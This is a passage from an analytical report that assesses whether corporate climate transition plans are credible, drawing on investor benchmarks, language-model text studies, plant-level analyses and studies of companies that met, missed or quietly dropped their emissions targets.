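Oil and gas companies also do better on promises than on measures to cut methane from their own operations, where their customers' emissions are not an issue. The International Energy Agency's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) gave companies an average of 9 points out of 25 for methane commitments. They earned 66% of the points available for setting targets. They earned only 18% for implementation strategies and 21% for disclosure, according to OGN's *Oil and Gas firms fall short of emissions pledges*, a trade press report on the same assessment of 116 companies. A high score was possible, since the ten best companies scored between 20 and 23.

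OGN called this pattern greenwashing, but the scores show only that the plans are incomplete.

### Spending and measures in four industries

TPI asks whether a company has said its spending matches its targets. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Advancing corporate transition planning to enable a fossil free future* (2026) compared the spending itself with what a 1.5°C path would require. The alliance, which ranks large companies on social and environmental issues, assessed 280 of them in four industries.

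| | Oil and gas | Electric utilities | Steel | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies assessed | 100 | 89 | 57 | 34 |
| With a valid long-term target | 8 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Share of the industry's main emissions those targets cover | 9% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Reporting low-carbon capital spending | 32 | 31 | 14 | 12 |
| Average low-carbon share among those reporting | 19% | 51% | 15% | 32% |
| Share expected on a 1.5°C path | 77% | 95% | 80% | 80% |
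| Putting substantial measures into practice | 31 | 28 | 13 | 21 |

The main emissions are Scope 3 for oil and gas and for cars, Scopes 1 and 2 for utilities, and direct emissions for steel. The spending test covered 96 of the 100 oil and gas companies. The 77% figure is calculated from the gap the alliance reported.

In this assessment, a target is "valid" if it comes with enough information for an outsider to check it against a 1.5°C path, even if the target turns out to be too weak. In oil and gas, 22 companies had a long-term Scope 3 target, but only 8 had a valid one. The alliance suggests that most oil and gas companies either do not expect the transition soon or see no viable way through it for themselves. That may be true of many, but a missing target is poor evidence of what managers believe, since a company might also avoid setting one for fear of being sued over it.

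The spending averages are probably too favourable, because they leave out companies that reported nothing. If the 64 oil and gas companies that did not report had no low-carbon spending, the industry's average would drop from 19% to about 6%. The true figure is probably between the two. Twelve oil and gas companies also published their spending plans for the following year, which again averaged 19%, so there is no sign of an increase.

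A few companies have already reached the expected levels. The utilities Ørsted, EDP and RWE put more than 93% of their capital spending into low-carbon activities, Suzuki put 89%, and SK Innovation was the only oil and gas company to pass its benchmark, with 88%. No steel company came close; the highest share was 51%. Among carmakers, 24 of the 34 had committed to low-carbon business models, but only 12 disclosed what they spent on them.

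These industries also depend on one another. Steelmakers need cheap renewable power to make steel with green hydrogen, and carmakers need that steel to lower their suppliers' emissions. A steelmaker with a fully funded plan could therefore still fail because utilities had invested too little, much as Tarn's capture unit could fail for lack of a pipeline.

The alliance concludes that stronger policy leads to better corporate plans, and it recommends compulsory disclosure and transition planning for large companies. Utilities and carmakers face clearer rules than oil and steel companies, and they did better on most of its measures. But they also sell directly to the public, and they have mature technologies to switch to, which is how TPI explained their faster cuts. Four industries are too few to separate these causes. Dietz and colleagues found a similar pattern across countries. Several policies,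 including carbon pricing and compulsory disclosure, were associated with better scores on management or targets. Countries with such policies also tend to be richer, so this is only weak evidence that a disclosure law would improve a company's plan.

### Climate Action 100+, Net Zero Tracker and the NewClimate Institute

Climate Action 100+ is a group of more than 600 investors that presses 164 of the largest corporate emitters to act. It reported in October 2025 that 8% of them, or about 13 companies, disclosed credible transition plans for meeting their own medium- and long-term targets (Climate Action 100+, 2025). This tests whether a company has explained how it will meet its target, so a company with a weak target can pass.

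Many more companies had targets than had such plans. About 85% had a medium-term target and 80% a long-term one, but only 41% had a short-term one. Only 2% met the group's overall criteria for lobbying in line with the Paris Agreement, down from 4% the year before. Large shareholders have singled out these companies for attention, in some cases for years, but investor pressure has not been enough to produce detailed plans at most of them.

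Emissions had nevertheless started to fall. Over the previous three years, 69% of the companies had reduced their total Scope 1 and 2 emissions, and 32% had cut their emissions intensity as fast as a 1.5°C path requires. Among companies assessed in both 2024 and 2025, the number cutting intensity that fast rose from 31 to 37. Four times as many companies were cutting intensity fast enough as were disclosing a credible plan. Some of them may have good plans that they have not published, and others may have cut intensity because renewable power became cheaper or because they changed what they produce.

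*What we've learned from four years of assessing corporate climate action*, by Day and Ock of the NewClimate Institute, is gloomier. The institute's Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor has reviewed companies' climate strategies since 2022. Day and Ock write that pledges have surged over the past decade but real-world emissions reductions remain limited. This is compatible with Climate Action 100+'s 69% figure, which counts reductions of any size and leaves out Scope 3.

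The most recent count is Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), which a research consortium published in November. It covered 1,957 large listed companies, of which 1,246 (64%) had a net zero target. Of the companies with targets, 78% (about 970) had an implementation plan, up from 69% in 2025, and 11% (about 137) met all seven of the tracker's minimum integrity criteria, up from 7%. The companies that met every criterion were 7% of all those covered.

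As with CDP's indicators, the rate is low partly because companies must meet every criterion. If the seven criteria were independent, a pass rate of 73% on each would produce the 11%. The typical company with a net zero target may therefore fall short on only one or two. The improvement is less reassuring than it looks, because in a separate analysis of the 50 largest companies, the tracker found that more were weakening or dropping targets than strengthening them.

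### What happens when assessors disagree

Assessors can reach very different results for the same industry, as they have for steel. Climate Action 100+ reports that every steel company it covers has a long-term target aligned with 1.5°C, while the World Benchmarking Alliance found that only 10 of its 57 steel companies had a long-term target clear enough to check. Both can be right, because the alliance's sample is wider, whereas Climate Action 100+ follows a select group of large emitters whose shareholders have pressed them for such targets.

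Results depend on the wording of the question as much as on the sample. TPI found that 2% of companies had aligned their capital spending with their long-term targets. In the alliance's assessment, 89 of 276 companies (32%) reported some low-carbon capital spending. TPI's test requires spending to match a target, while the alliance's requires only a reported figure, so the same company could easily fail the first and pass the second.

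Neither contrast compares two verdicts on the same company, which an investor choosing between assessors would want to see. The study of ten assessments mentioned earlier, however, started from the observation that those assessments give inconsistent results for the same companies. TPI's two scores also often conflict for oil and gas companies, although each is meant to measure something different.

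| Assessor | Companies | What the test asks | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPI Centre | 2,000 | Capital spending aligned with long-term targets | 2% |
| Climate Action 100+ | 164 | A disclosed, credible plan for the company's own targets | 8% |
| Net Zero Tracker | 1,246 | All seven integrity criteria for a net zero target | 11% |
| World Benchmarking Alliance | 280 | A valid long-term target for the main emissions | 18% |
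| TPI Centre | 554 | A 2050 target aligned with 1.5°C | 30% |

How this disagreement affects the claim that few plans are credible depends on how it arises. Suppose three assessors grade the same 100 companies and each passes ten. If all three pass the same ten, the other 90 fail every test. If they pass entirely different companies, 30 pass one test each and 70 fail all three. Most companies would therefore fail every test even if the assessors disagreed completely about which ones should pass.

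Disagreement among assessors casts much more doubt on good marks than on bad ones. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 plans are credible and that an assessor misjudges 10% of the credible plans and 10% of the rest. It will pass 45 of the credible plans and 95 of the other 950. Only about a third of its passes will be correct, compared with more than 99% of its fails. An investor who buys shares in the companies that pass could therefore be wrong about most of them, even though the assessor is right that most plans fall short.

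Assessors that test different things can disagree and both be right, but the example treats their disagreement as error. The claim also fails under some definitions of a credible plan. If any implementation plan counts, Net Zero Tracker's 78% figure means that most companies with net zero targets have one.

The five low pass rates are also not independent of one another, because the disclosure part of the Climate Action 100+ benchmark is based on TPI's data, and any mistake in the data affects both. TPI, the World Benchmarking Alliance and Climate Action 100+ also concentrate on large emitters, many in industries such as steel and oil where cutting emissions is hardest, so their results may be too pessimistic for retailers or software companies. The tests may also change, because TPI Centre's *Consultation on the Management Quality framework* (2026) proposed a new version of the method in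 September.

All of these assessors rely largely on what companies publish, so they would also share any error that greenhushing causes, and their agreement would not rule it out.

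## Academic studies of plan texts, budgets and assets

Benchmarks such as TPI's mostly record whether a company has published certain information. Academic researchers have asked how vague the published wording is, whether spending matches the targets, and whether the emissions path a company promises is possible with its plants. Most of these studies still depend on company reports, so they have some of the same limitations as the benchmarks.

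### How a language model identifies vague commitments

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) measured how vague companies were about their climate commitments in about 14,600 annual reports for 2010 to 2020. The companies were in the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in developed countries. The study's "cheap talk index" is the percentage of vague paragraphs among those in a report that deal with climate commitments or actions. A report with 20 such paragraphs, 12 of them vague, would score 60%.

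Reading so many reports by hand would take years, so the researchers trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort the paragraphs. They started with a small general-purpose model and trained it further on about two million paragraphs from news stories, research abstracts and company reports to improve its handling of climate vocabulary. Experts then labelled a sample of paragraphs as specific or non-specific. According to the rule quoted in IPE, a magazine for institutional investors, a paragraph is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets", and non-specific otherwise.

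Under this rule, "We are committed to a low-carbon future" is vague, while "We will replace coal with waste-derived fuel by 2030, saving 0.2 million tonnes a year" is specific. The researchers trained the model on the labelled examples until its answers mostly matched the experts'. For each new paragraph, the model turns the words into numbers that depend on the context, scores each label and picks the one with the higher score. A second classifier, trained in the same way, picks out paragraphs about commitments and actions. The specificity classifier works on whole paragraphs, and its developers warn in ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-specificity* that it may do badly on single sentences.

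*Dataset Card for climate_specificity* lists 1,000 labelled paragraphs for training this classifier and a separate 320 for testing it. A test of that size measures accuracy fairly precisely. If the classifier got 85% right, for example, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. But accuracy here means only agreement with the experts' labels, so the test can't show whether a company that writes vaguely is insincere.

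Random mistakes by the classifier would make companies look more alike than they are. If it mislabels 15% of vague paragraphs and 15% of the rest, a company with 60% vague paragraphs would score 57% and one with 30% would score 36%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 21. Such errors would weaken any link between vagueness and emissions, so they are unlikely to have created the links the study found. Systematic errors, such as mistaking one company's jargon for detail, could distort the results more.

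### What vague wording goes with

Bingler and colleagues wrote in a blog post on their research that companies' climate commitments grew by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, while cheap talk grew by almost 80%. They also tested which climate initiatives were associated with more specific wording, and so with a lower score on their cheap talk index. In slides on a working version of the paper, they report that the index was about 4 to 6 percentage points lower for companies that the investors in Climate Action 100+ had singled out than for others in the same country, industry and year. It was 3 to 4 points higher for companies that publicly supported the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), whose reporting recommendations were voluntary. Having a target under the Science Based Targets initiative made no clear difference.

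*Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, concluded that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk. The later evidence is less clear-cut, because the difference between supporters and other companies fell to between 2 and 3 points in 2017 to 2020 and could be due to chance.

For AI risk plans, these results suggest that signing up to a voluntary framework does little to make a company's promises more precise, whereas pressure from named investors might. However, the study compares different companies and does not isolate what happened to each one after investors approached it. Climate Action 100+ picked very large emitters, which may already have had more concrete projects to describe.

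The link with emissions is also weaker than the researchers' summary suggests. They conclude that "cheap talkers" increase their emissions more, but the slides show no such relationship over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. From 2017 to 2020 the relationship was strong for total emissions, which include Scope 3, but for Scopes 1 and 2 it was clear in only one of two versions of the test. Most of the evidence therefore comes from Scope 3 emissions, which are the hardest to measure and which data providers often have to estimate.

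A company can also improve its score on the index by saying less. If Tarn deleted eight of its 12 vague paragraphs, its index would fall from 60% to 33% even if its conduct stayed the same. Tarn could also replace them with precise statements about a 10% target, since the index does not measure ambition. Software makes this kind of editing easier. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) examined how analysts use large language models to evaluate climate disclosures and how companies use them to improve the same documents, whether or not they intend to greenwash. A measure that worked on reports from 2010 may therefore work less well on reports written with such tools.

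Companies may also imitate one another. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used ClimateBERT-family classifiers to examine whether the climate disclosures of 828 US-listed companies follow a common pattern. If they do, a specific paragraph may reflect what the rest of the industry writes more than what the company intends to do.

### Comparing targets with implementation

Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to assess corporate climate transition disclosures*, looked for particular contents rather than vague wording. They developed 64 yes-or-no questions after reviewing 28 transition-plan frameworks and consulting more than 50 researchers and practitioners. They labelled a question "talk" if it concerned future targets or general management, and "walk" if it concerned specific activities that an outsider could already verify.

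To answer each question, their tool searches a company's sustainability report for relevant passages and gives them to GPT-4, a large language model, along with the question. GPT-4 then answers yes or no, explains why and cites the passages. Restricting the model to the retrieved passages makes it less likely to invent facts, and a reader can check the citations. But if the search misses the passage where the company disclosed the information, the tool will probably wrongly answer no.

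The researchers tested the tool with 28 people from 26 organisations, including regulators, investors and campaign groups, who evaluated 396 answers. Of these participants, 81% found that it summarised the relevant content correctly without making anything up. Eleven trusted its answers only partially, and three did not trust them. A stricter test would have had participants answer the same questions without seeing the tool's answers, then counted how often the two differed.

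The team then applied the tool to the 2022 sustainability reports of 143 companies on the Climate Action 100+ list. On average the reports contained information on 23 of the 64 questions (36%), and the best one covered 43 (67%). The researchers conclude that companies disclose more about targets than about implementation.

The questions with the most and fewest positive answers partly support this:

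| | Questions | "Talk" | "Walk" | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most often disclosed | 7 | 4 | 3 | Interim targets; board oversight; Scope 1 emissions; renewable energy strategy |
| Least often disclosed | 6 | 2 | 4 | Tying a higher share of bonuses to the plan; closing fossil fuel infrastructure; permanence of offsets |

Nearly half of the most common disclosures are about action, so the split is less sharp than the slogan "talk versus walk" implies. It also depends on how difficult the questions are. A company passes one of the most common "walk" questions by reporting last year's Scope 1 emissions, but to pass one of the rarest it must provide comprehensive evidence that it "fully and completely" integrates its climate strategy into everything from product development to human resources. Hardly any company could do that, whatever its intentions. Two more of the rarest questions are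 about ending fossil fuel exploration and closing supply infrastructure, and a carmaker or food company may have nothing to report on either.

Companies with more complete disclosures tended to have lower emissions, except for total Scope 2 emissions. The researchers call this logical, because cleaner companies have good reason to advertise their record, and alarming, because the heaviest polluters seem more reluctant to explain their plans. The pattern varied between industries. The data cover a single year and do not show that writing a fuller plan led any company to cut emissions.

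### Whether the money follows the targets

A plan's wording is a poor guide to whether the company has funded it. Klein and colleagues tried to find better evidence by testing which financial characteristics go with ambitious targets. Their study found that targets were weakest for 2035. In oil and gas, only 4% of companies had targets aligned with 1.5°C for 2027/28 and 12% for 2050.

For each of the three dates, Klein and colleagues placed every company's targets on a four-step scale, from meeting none of TPI's benchmarks to meeting the 1.5°C benchmark. They estimated how a financial characteristic changed the odds of being on a higher step, allowing for differences in region, industry, size and environmental rating. The final models used about 369 companies with complete data.

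In their most striking result, companies that disclosed that their capital spending was aligned with their climate targets had almost ten times the odds of other companies of being on a higher step for 2050. Merely reporting some "green" spending made no clear difference. The authors conclude that aligned spending is a credible signal of a company's long-term intentions.

This conclusion rests on very few companies. Only about ten of the roughly 2,000 companies in the wider dataset (0.5%) disclosed aligned spending, and some of those may not have been among the 369. For 2027/28 and 2035, disclosing companies instead had about 90% lower odds of being on a higher step. The authors suggest that pioneers may have run into difficulties, or may be more honest about falling short. A few unusual companies could also have produced both results. The authors tried statistical models with looser assumptions,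 but the calculations failed because the disclosures were so rare.

In this study, 0.5% of companies disclosed aligned spending and 2.2% disclosed plans to phase out spending on carbon-intensive assets. TPI's 2025 report, with a similar sample size, has these figures roughly reversed. The definitions or dates may differ. Until this is explained, it is safer to say that detailed spending disclosures are rare than to rely on the effect of one kind.

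The results on financing costs are mixed. The study's hypothesis was that companies with lower financing costs would have more ambitious targets, because low-carbon plants need a lot of capital up front. Its measure was the weighted average cost of capital, the average return a company has to offer its lenders and shareholders. A simple correlation supported the hypothesis, but the result reversed for 2050 when companies were compared within the same industry and region. An increase of one standard deviation in the cost of capital was then associated with 48% higher odds of a more ambitious target. The abstract nevertheless links lower financing costs to more credible plans, and a separate test using the cost of long-term debt supports that claim.

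The authors suggest that expensive capital makes long oil and gas projects less attractive than renewable ones. This could be true, but they offered this explanation after the data had contradicted their hypothesis. The study also used data from a single point in time, so it can't establish whether financing costs influence plans or the reverse.

The outcome in these tests is the ambition of a company's targets, as TPI assesses it, so even a perfect result would not show whether companies with aligned spending go on to cut their emissions.

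Klein and colleagues also note that a serious company might fail a test of long-term funding because companies rarely commit capital more than a few years ahead. Holcim, a Swiss cement company, has published a plan to spend over 4 billion Swiss francs on decarbonisation by 2032, and follows European guidance that recommends a horizon of five to ten years. Enel, an Italian utility, plans to stop generating power from coal by 2027 and from all fossil fuels by 2040, but has disclosed no spending plans beyond 2027. TPI looks for spending plans that reach to 2050. Some of the apparent funding gap therefore comes from asking companies for budgets they do not normally draw up.

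This can't excuse the missing figures for the next five years. The authors also found that companies with incomplete financial data had less ambitious targets, averaging 1.15 on the scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.71 for the rest. They argue that investors should treat missing spending data as a bad sign. They are probably right on average, though a company may also keep its budget private for commercial reasons.

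Small Australian studies reached similar conclusions. A Monash University study of 16 companies found that 11 claimed to have allocated funds, but only seven disclosed how they calculated or weighed climate costs. The University of Technology Sydney's *net zero integrity assessment* covered ten companies. Most had a public pledge or plan, but none had one that was comprehensive, quantified, funded and independently verified. *Australia's Big Companies Face Critical Net Zero Investment Gap*, a report by the investor group IGCC, found that 66% of the 200 largest listed companies had made net zero commitments, but few had adequately built climate into how they allocate capital. The report tested only 12 companies in detail, and IGCC campaigns for stronger climate policy.

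### Checking a plan against a company's plants

A plan's totals can add up even when the company is about to make an investment that contradicts them. An analyst can look for this by starting with the company's plants. For Tarn, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. List every kiln, with its output, its emissions and the date of its next major rebuild.
2. Apply the changes that the plan promises for each kiln, such as a new fuel or a capture unit, in the year they are due.
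3. Add up the emissions for each year to get the path that these plants would produce.
4. Compare this path with one for the sector that is consistent with the Paris Agreement.
5. Identify the kilns that will soon need new investment, because rebuilding them could commit Tarn to decades of further emissions.

Suppose the kiln that Tarn will rebuild in 2028 emits 0.6 million tonnes a year after the switch to new fuel and less clinker. If it were still running in 2050 without carbon capture, it alone would emit three times the 0.2 million tonnes the plan allows for all of Tarn's Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Readers could not detect this problem from Tarn's targets for 2030 and 2035.

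In *Assessing Corporate Transition Plans using a Production Asset-Based Planning Approach* (2024), Kampmann, Rekker and colleagues developed an open-source method that uses data on individual plants to estimate the carbon dioxide a company would emit under its stated plans. They applied it to ten electric utilities and ten steel companies and found that only three of the 20 plans were compatible with the Paris benchmarks.

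They also found that 12% of the utilities' carbon-intensive assets and 42% of the steel companies' would need reinvestment before 2030, so steelmakers will soon decide what to do with a large share of their most polluting plants. In Klein and colleagues' data, 61% of steel companies had a 2050 target aligned with 1.5°C. Many of those targets will be hard to reach if the companies rebuild old furnaces in their present form.

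An advantage of the method is that it relies on physical assets, such as furnaces, which exist whether or not the company reports them. But the sample is too small for a general estimate. If the 20 companies had been chosen at random, three passes would be consistent with a true pass rate of anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The analysts also still rely on what the company says it intends to do. If Tarn falsely promised to close the kiln in 2040, the method would produce a path that looked better than Tarn's real prospects.

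### Why some companies produce credible plans

In *An economic foundation for assessing the credibility of corporate net zero transition*, Chan, Cheung and Shen (2024) build a theoretical model in which a company's claim is credible if it is incentive-compatible, meaning that carrying it out would be in the company's own interest.

Tarn's capture unit costs €450 million to build and captures a million tonnes a year. Suppose it costs €35 per tonne to run, and that Tarn would otherwise pay a carbon price of €80 per tonne. The unit would then save €45 million a year and pay for itself in ten years, ignoring interest. With a carbon price of €45, it would save €10 million a year and take 45 years to pay for itself. Tarn's plan would be identical at either price, but its owners would have a strong reason to carry it out only at the higher one.

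According to Chan and colleagues, investors should look at a company's capacity to change and the urgency it faces, as well as its current emissions. They also propose a "litmus test" based on the concavity of the planned emissions path, meaning whether the yearly cuts grow or shrink over time. Tarn could reach its 2050 target for Scopes 1 and 2 by cutting 0.05 million tonnes a year until 2040 and about 0.3 million a year after that. A company with no intention of changing could publish this path, since it would have to do very little for 15 years. But an honest company might also choose it while waiting for capture technology to become cheaper. The shape of a path is more informative when an investor also knows whether the company could afford to cut emissions sooner. The test comes from theory, and investors would need to check it against what companies with differently shaped paths went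 on to do.

*International practices in climate transition plan reporting* (2025) examined which kinds of company produce credible plans. It covered 72 large banks, insurers and asset managers, and 78 large companies in industries such as mining, oil and gas, utilities and food. The researchers counted a plan as credible if it followed the recommendations of an international alliance of financial institutions or of the British taskforce described earlier, which is mainly a test of whether the plan is complete.

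Companies based in the EU or the UK were more likely to have a credible plan. A higher CDP score was also associated with credible plans among financial firms, but not among industrial ones. Broader measures of a country's institutions made no significant difference. The researchers call the results "largely supportive" of their predictions in the abstract but "equivocal" in the executive summary. "Equivocal" is fairer, because one of the main predictions held for only about half of the sample.

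The two positive findings also partly result from how the study measured them. British companies may do well on a British taskforce's recommendations because they are more familiar with them. CDP's questionnaire asks about transition plans, so a company with a good plan can expect a better CDP score. The study also found signs of greenhushing among financial firms.

Klein and colleagues also found more ambitious near- and medium-term targets in Europe, and took this as a sign that compulsory frameworks can influence companies. But their data date from 2024, before the first companies reported under the EU's new standards in 2025. The rules may have influenced companies before then, but European companies also faced other pressures, such as carbon prices.

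### Common weaknesses and shared sources

Companies provide the least evidence on money and on what will happen to their most polluting assets. They are much more likely to publish interim targets and describe how the board oversees them.

| Study | Companies | Evidence used | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingler and colleagues | About 1,500 | Annual reports | Specific commitments |
| Colesanti Senni and colleagues | 143 | Sustainability reports | Bonuses, full integration into the business, closing fossil fuel assets |
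| Klein and colleagues | 411 | TPI assessments and financial data | Targets for 2035; disclosure of aligned spending |
| Kampmann and colleagues | 20 | Plant data and stated plans | Compatibility of plants and plans with the Paris benchmarks |

The agreement among the four studies is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent. Klein and colleagues used TPI's assessments, which rest on published company documents like those the two text studies analysed, so several of the findings come from much the same reports.

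Suppose that 30 of 100 companies have fully funded their plans but only two have said so. An investor benchmark, a language model and a statistical study of disclosures could all produce a count of two, and more studies of the same kind would not change it. Their agreement would be good evidence that companies do not publish their budgets, but little evidence of whether the budgets exist.

Kampmann and colleagues' plant data are the best check on this problem, because they are closer to what a company will physically have to change. They also suggest a gap between plans and the Paris benchmarks, but they cover only 20 companies. An outsider still can't tell from them whether a board has approved the money for a conversion, and would need to see investment decisions, construction contracts or closures.

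The two text studies also compared companies' reports with their emissions, but the links they found were patchy. A precise, detailed report is therefore only a modest reason to expect a company to cut its emissions.

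## Outcome studies: whether companies met, missed or dropped their targets

The most direct test of a climate target is to compare the company's emissions at the deadline with what it promised. Researchers can't yet do this for the many current targets that run to 2030 or 2050, but they can for an older group that ended in 2020. They can also check whether companies with newer targets are cutting emissions faster than companies without them.

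### Targets that ended in 2020

In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of 1,041 companies' emissions targets for 2020, mainly in the companies' answers to CDP. This piece summarises a working paper, and the final study appeared in *Nature Climate Change* in early 2025.

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61% |
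| Missed the target | 88 | 8% |
| No outcome found | 320 | 31% |

The researchers call the 320 companies "disappeared". Some had stopped reporting progress on their target, and others had moved the goal to a later year. The researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming these companies, but Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) found an example in public documents. In 2017 the airline Finnair announced it would cut its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention the target. It had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

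Among the 721 companies that reported an outcome, only 12% had missed their target. This makes companies look more successful than they were, because those that were behind had more reason to stay silent. The researchers could estimate the result for 117 of the 320 companies that reported no outcome, and 63% of those 117 would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 200 more companies would have missed, bringing the total to roughly 290, or 28% of the sample. This is a rough estimate, because the 117 had all promised to cut their total emissions and the others may have had easier targets.

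Even so, about seven in ten companies would have met their targets, which counts against the claim that companies usually break their climate promises. This may partly be because the promises were modest, as Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute told Columbia News Service. The deadline also fell in the first year of the pandemic, when many companies' emissions dropped because they were producing and travelling less.

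### What happened to the companies that missed

The 88 companies that missed their targets faced very few consequences, and few people would have known about the misses. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies. Only 26 reports acknowledged the miss, 16 of them explicitly. The researchers found 12 press releases about targets that companies had met, but none about missed targets. News media covered three of the 88 misses, and all three companies had admitted the miss in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

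They then tested whether these outcomes had consequences. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly, and companies that missed their targets faced no significant penalty in shareholder proposals, the tone of their press coverage or their environmental ratings. New targets, by contrast, attracted wide coverage, and rating agencies treated them as good news.

These tests cover few companies, so they could have failed to detect a small penalty. Investors also can't react to a missed target they haven't heard about. The result is better evidence that missed targets went unnoticed than that investors would ignore a well-publicised one. This distinction matters for any law that would force companies to publish their results.

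A later paper by the same team, *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), suggests that investors do pay attention to promises. The team used generative AI to identify 2,417 announcements of new targets. Share prices tended to fall after an announcement, and they fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible. The companies with the larger falls went on to cut their emissions more. Investors may have recognised which companies meant to spend money on their targets and valued their shares lower as a result. The researchers suggest that companies set targets anyway because they expect to benefit once climate regulation arrives, and because some executives' pay depends on environmental goals.

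### Whether tougher targets go with larger cuts

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *From targets to transformation* (2025) compared companies' Scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2019 to 2024 with what a 1.5°C path for their sector allowed. Only 52% of the 1,260 companies it assessed had reported these emissions consistently enough for the comparison. It found that 82% of companies, which must mean 82% of those with usable data, had emitted more than their path allowed. Together they exceeded their paths by about 2.4 billion tonnes, while the other 18% emitted about 1 billion tonnes less than theirs allowed.

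The more ambitious companies' targets were, the more likely the companies were to be on track. More than half of those aiming to cut operational emissions by at least 60% were on track. But few companies had explained how they would meet their targets. Of those with ambitious targets, 40% described relevant measures, 12% also quantified the expected savings, and 2.6% also gave the investment needed. How ambitious a company's target is may therefore predict its emissions better than the detail in its plan, although the alliance published no direct comparison.

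The alliance concludes that ambitious targets drive emissions cuts. Its data are also consistent with the cuts coming first, because a company whose emissions had been falling since 2019 could comfortably announce an ambitious target in 2022.

### Selection: who sets targets in the first place

Suppose Tarn Cement's board decides to close its oldest kiln because it is worn out, which will cut the company's emissions by 10%. The next year Tarn announces a target of cutting emissions by 10%, and later meets it. The target had no effect on emissions, but a simple comparison of companies with and without targets would count Tarn as one that set a target and then cut its emissions. Researchers call this problem selection. Companies that set targets differ from the rest in ways that would have affected their emissions anyway.

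The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) had validated targets for more than 10,000 companies by January 2026 (SBTi, 2026). An early analysis, reported in BusinessGreen's *Firms with science-based targets have slashed emissions a quarter since Paris Agreement*, presented these companies' emissions cuts as a sign of the initiative's success. But research summarised by Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) in *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* found that companies with a record of setting and achieving ambitious targets were more likely to join. Another study found that many companies met their target in the same year that the initiative approved it, so they had made most of the cuts before they had a validated target.

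Researchers can separate a target's effect from selection by comparing each company that sets a target with a similar one that has not. Suppose that emissions fall from 100 to 88 over several years at companies with targets, and from 100 to 96 at all other companies. Comparing these two groups gives an estimated effect of 8 points. If emissions fell from 100 to 91 at companies without targets that matched the first group in size, industry and past emissions, the estimate shrinks to 3 points. This method, called difference-in-differences with matching, works only if emissions in the two matched groups would have followed similar paths without the targets. It can't account for factors researchers don't observe, such as a board's private decision to close a kiln.

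Sun and colleagues applied the method to more than 700 companies. A small portion of the early adopters improved their carbon performance four to five years after adopting a validated target, but the effect across all adopters was not always significant. The dirtiest companies in each industry did not improve. In some versions of the test, the cleanest 20% or 25% cut emissions more aggressively after adopting a target. Most of the companies had adopted their targets in 2020 or 2021, so Sun and colleagues warn that it is too early for a definite verdict.

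Other studies are more positive. Schüder and colleagues used matching on 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia, and followed them for up to four years after they joined the initiative. Participants did better on Scope 1 emissions and on one of the two standard measures of Scope 2, but showed no improvement on the other measure or on Scope 3. Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026), in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*, reported causal evidence that validated targets lead to cuts. They also found that a company's past emissions were the strongest predictor of its future ones, so researchers who don't match companies on past emissions can easily mistake an existing trend for an effect of the targets.

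Validated targets probably lead companies to make some cuts in the emissions they control directly. Simple comparisons overstate the effect, which is too recent to measure well for most companies.

### Net zero targets

Targets for 2050 are harder to evaluate, because a company can do nothing for years without breaking its promise. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, asked whether companies changed their behaviour soon after setting a long-term net zero target. Of the 1,972 large companies in their sample, 70 had announced one by 2019 and 1,236 by 2024.

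The researchers selected 906 companies by matching on market value, emissions, region, industry and the quality of climate management, then compared companies before and after they set a target with others that had not yet set one. Emissions tended to be lower two to three years after the announcement, but the margin of error always included zero. In *About those net zero targets*, an investment newsletter, Klement reads the charts as showing emissions about 15% lower after three years. A cut of that size would matter a great deal if it were real, so the study leaves open whether net zero targets have a useful effect or none.

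Dietz and Hastreiter also used TPI's measures of emissions per unit of physical output, which cover only about 200 companies but are more reliable. By these measures, companies that set targets in 2021 and 2022 did reduce their emissions intensity significantly. The sample was too small for matching, so the result could reflect which companies chose to set targets rather than the effect of the targets.

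Changes in management were easier to detect. After setting a target, companies moved ahead on demanding practices such as scenario planning and internal carbon pricing, though some, especially those that announced their target in 2021, had started beforehand. On basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy, companies without targets caught up. The authors conclude that a net zero target often formalizes a change of direction already under way.

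They set out three possible accounts of what a distant target does. A company might adopt one for show, or adopt one sincerely but postpone expensive decisions until it knows more about government policy and the cost of technology. Or the target might lead managers to focus on emissions and cut them sooner. In the first two cases, emissions would change little in the early years, so slow progress alone is weak evidence of greenwashing.

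### How a company can meet a target on paper

Schüder and colleagues' two results for Scope 2 differ because companies can calculate these emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the local grid's average emissions rate. The market-based method reflects what the company has contracted to buy, including renewable energy certificates. A renewable generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, which it can sell separately from the electricity. The buyer can then report that it used renewable power, even though the electricity reaching its plant has not changed.

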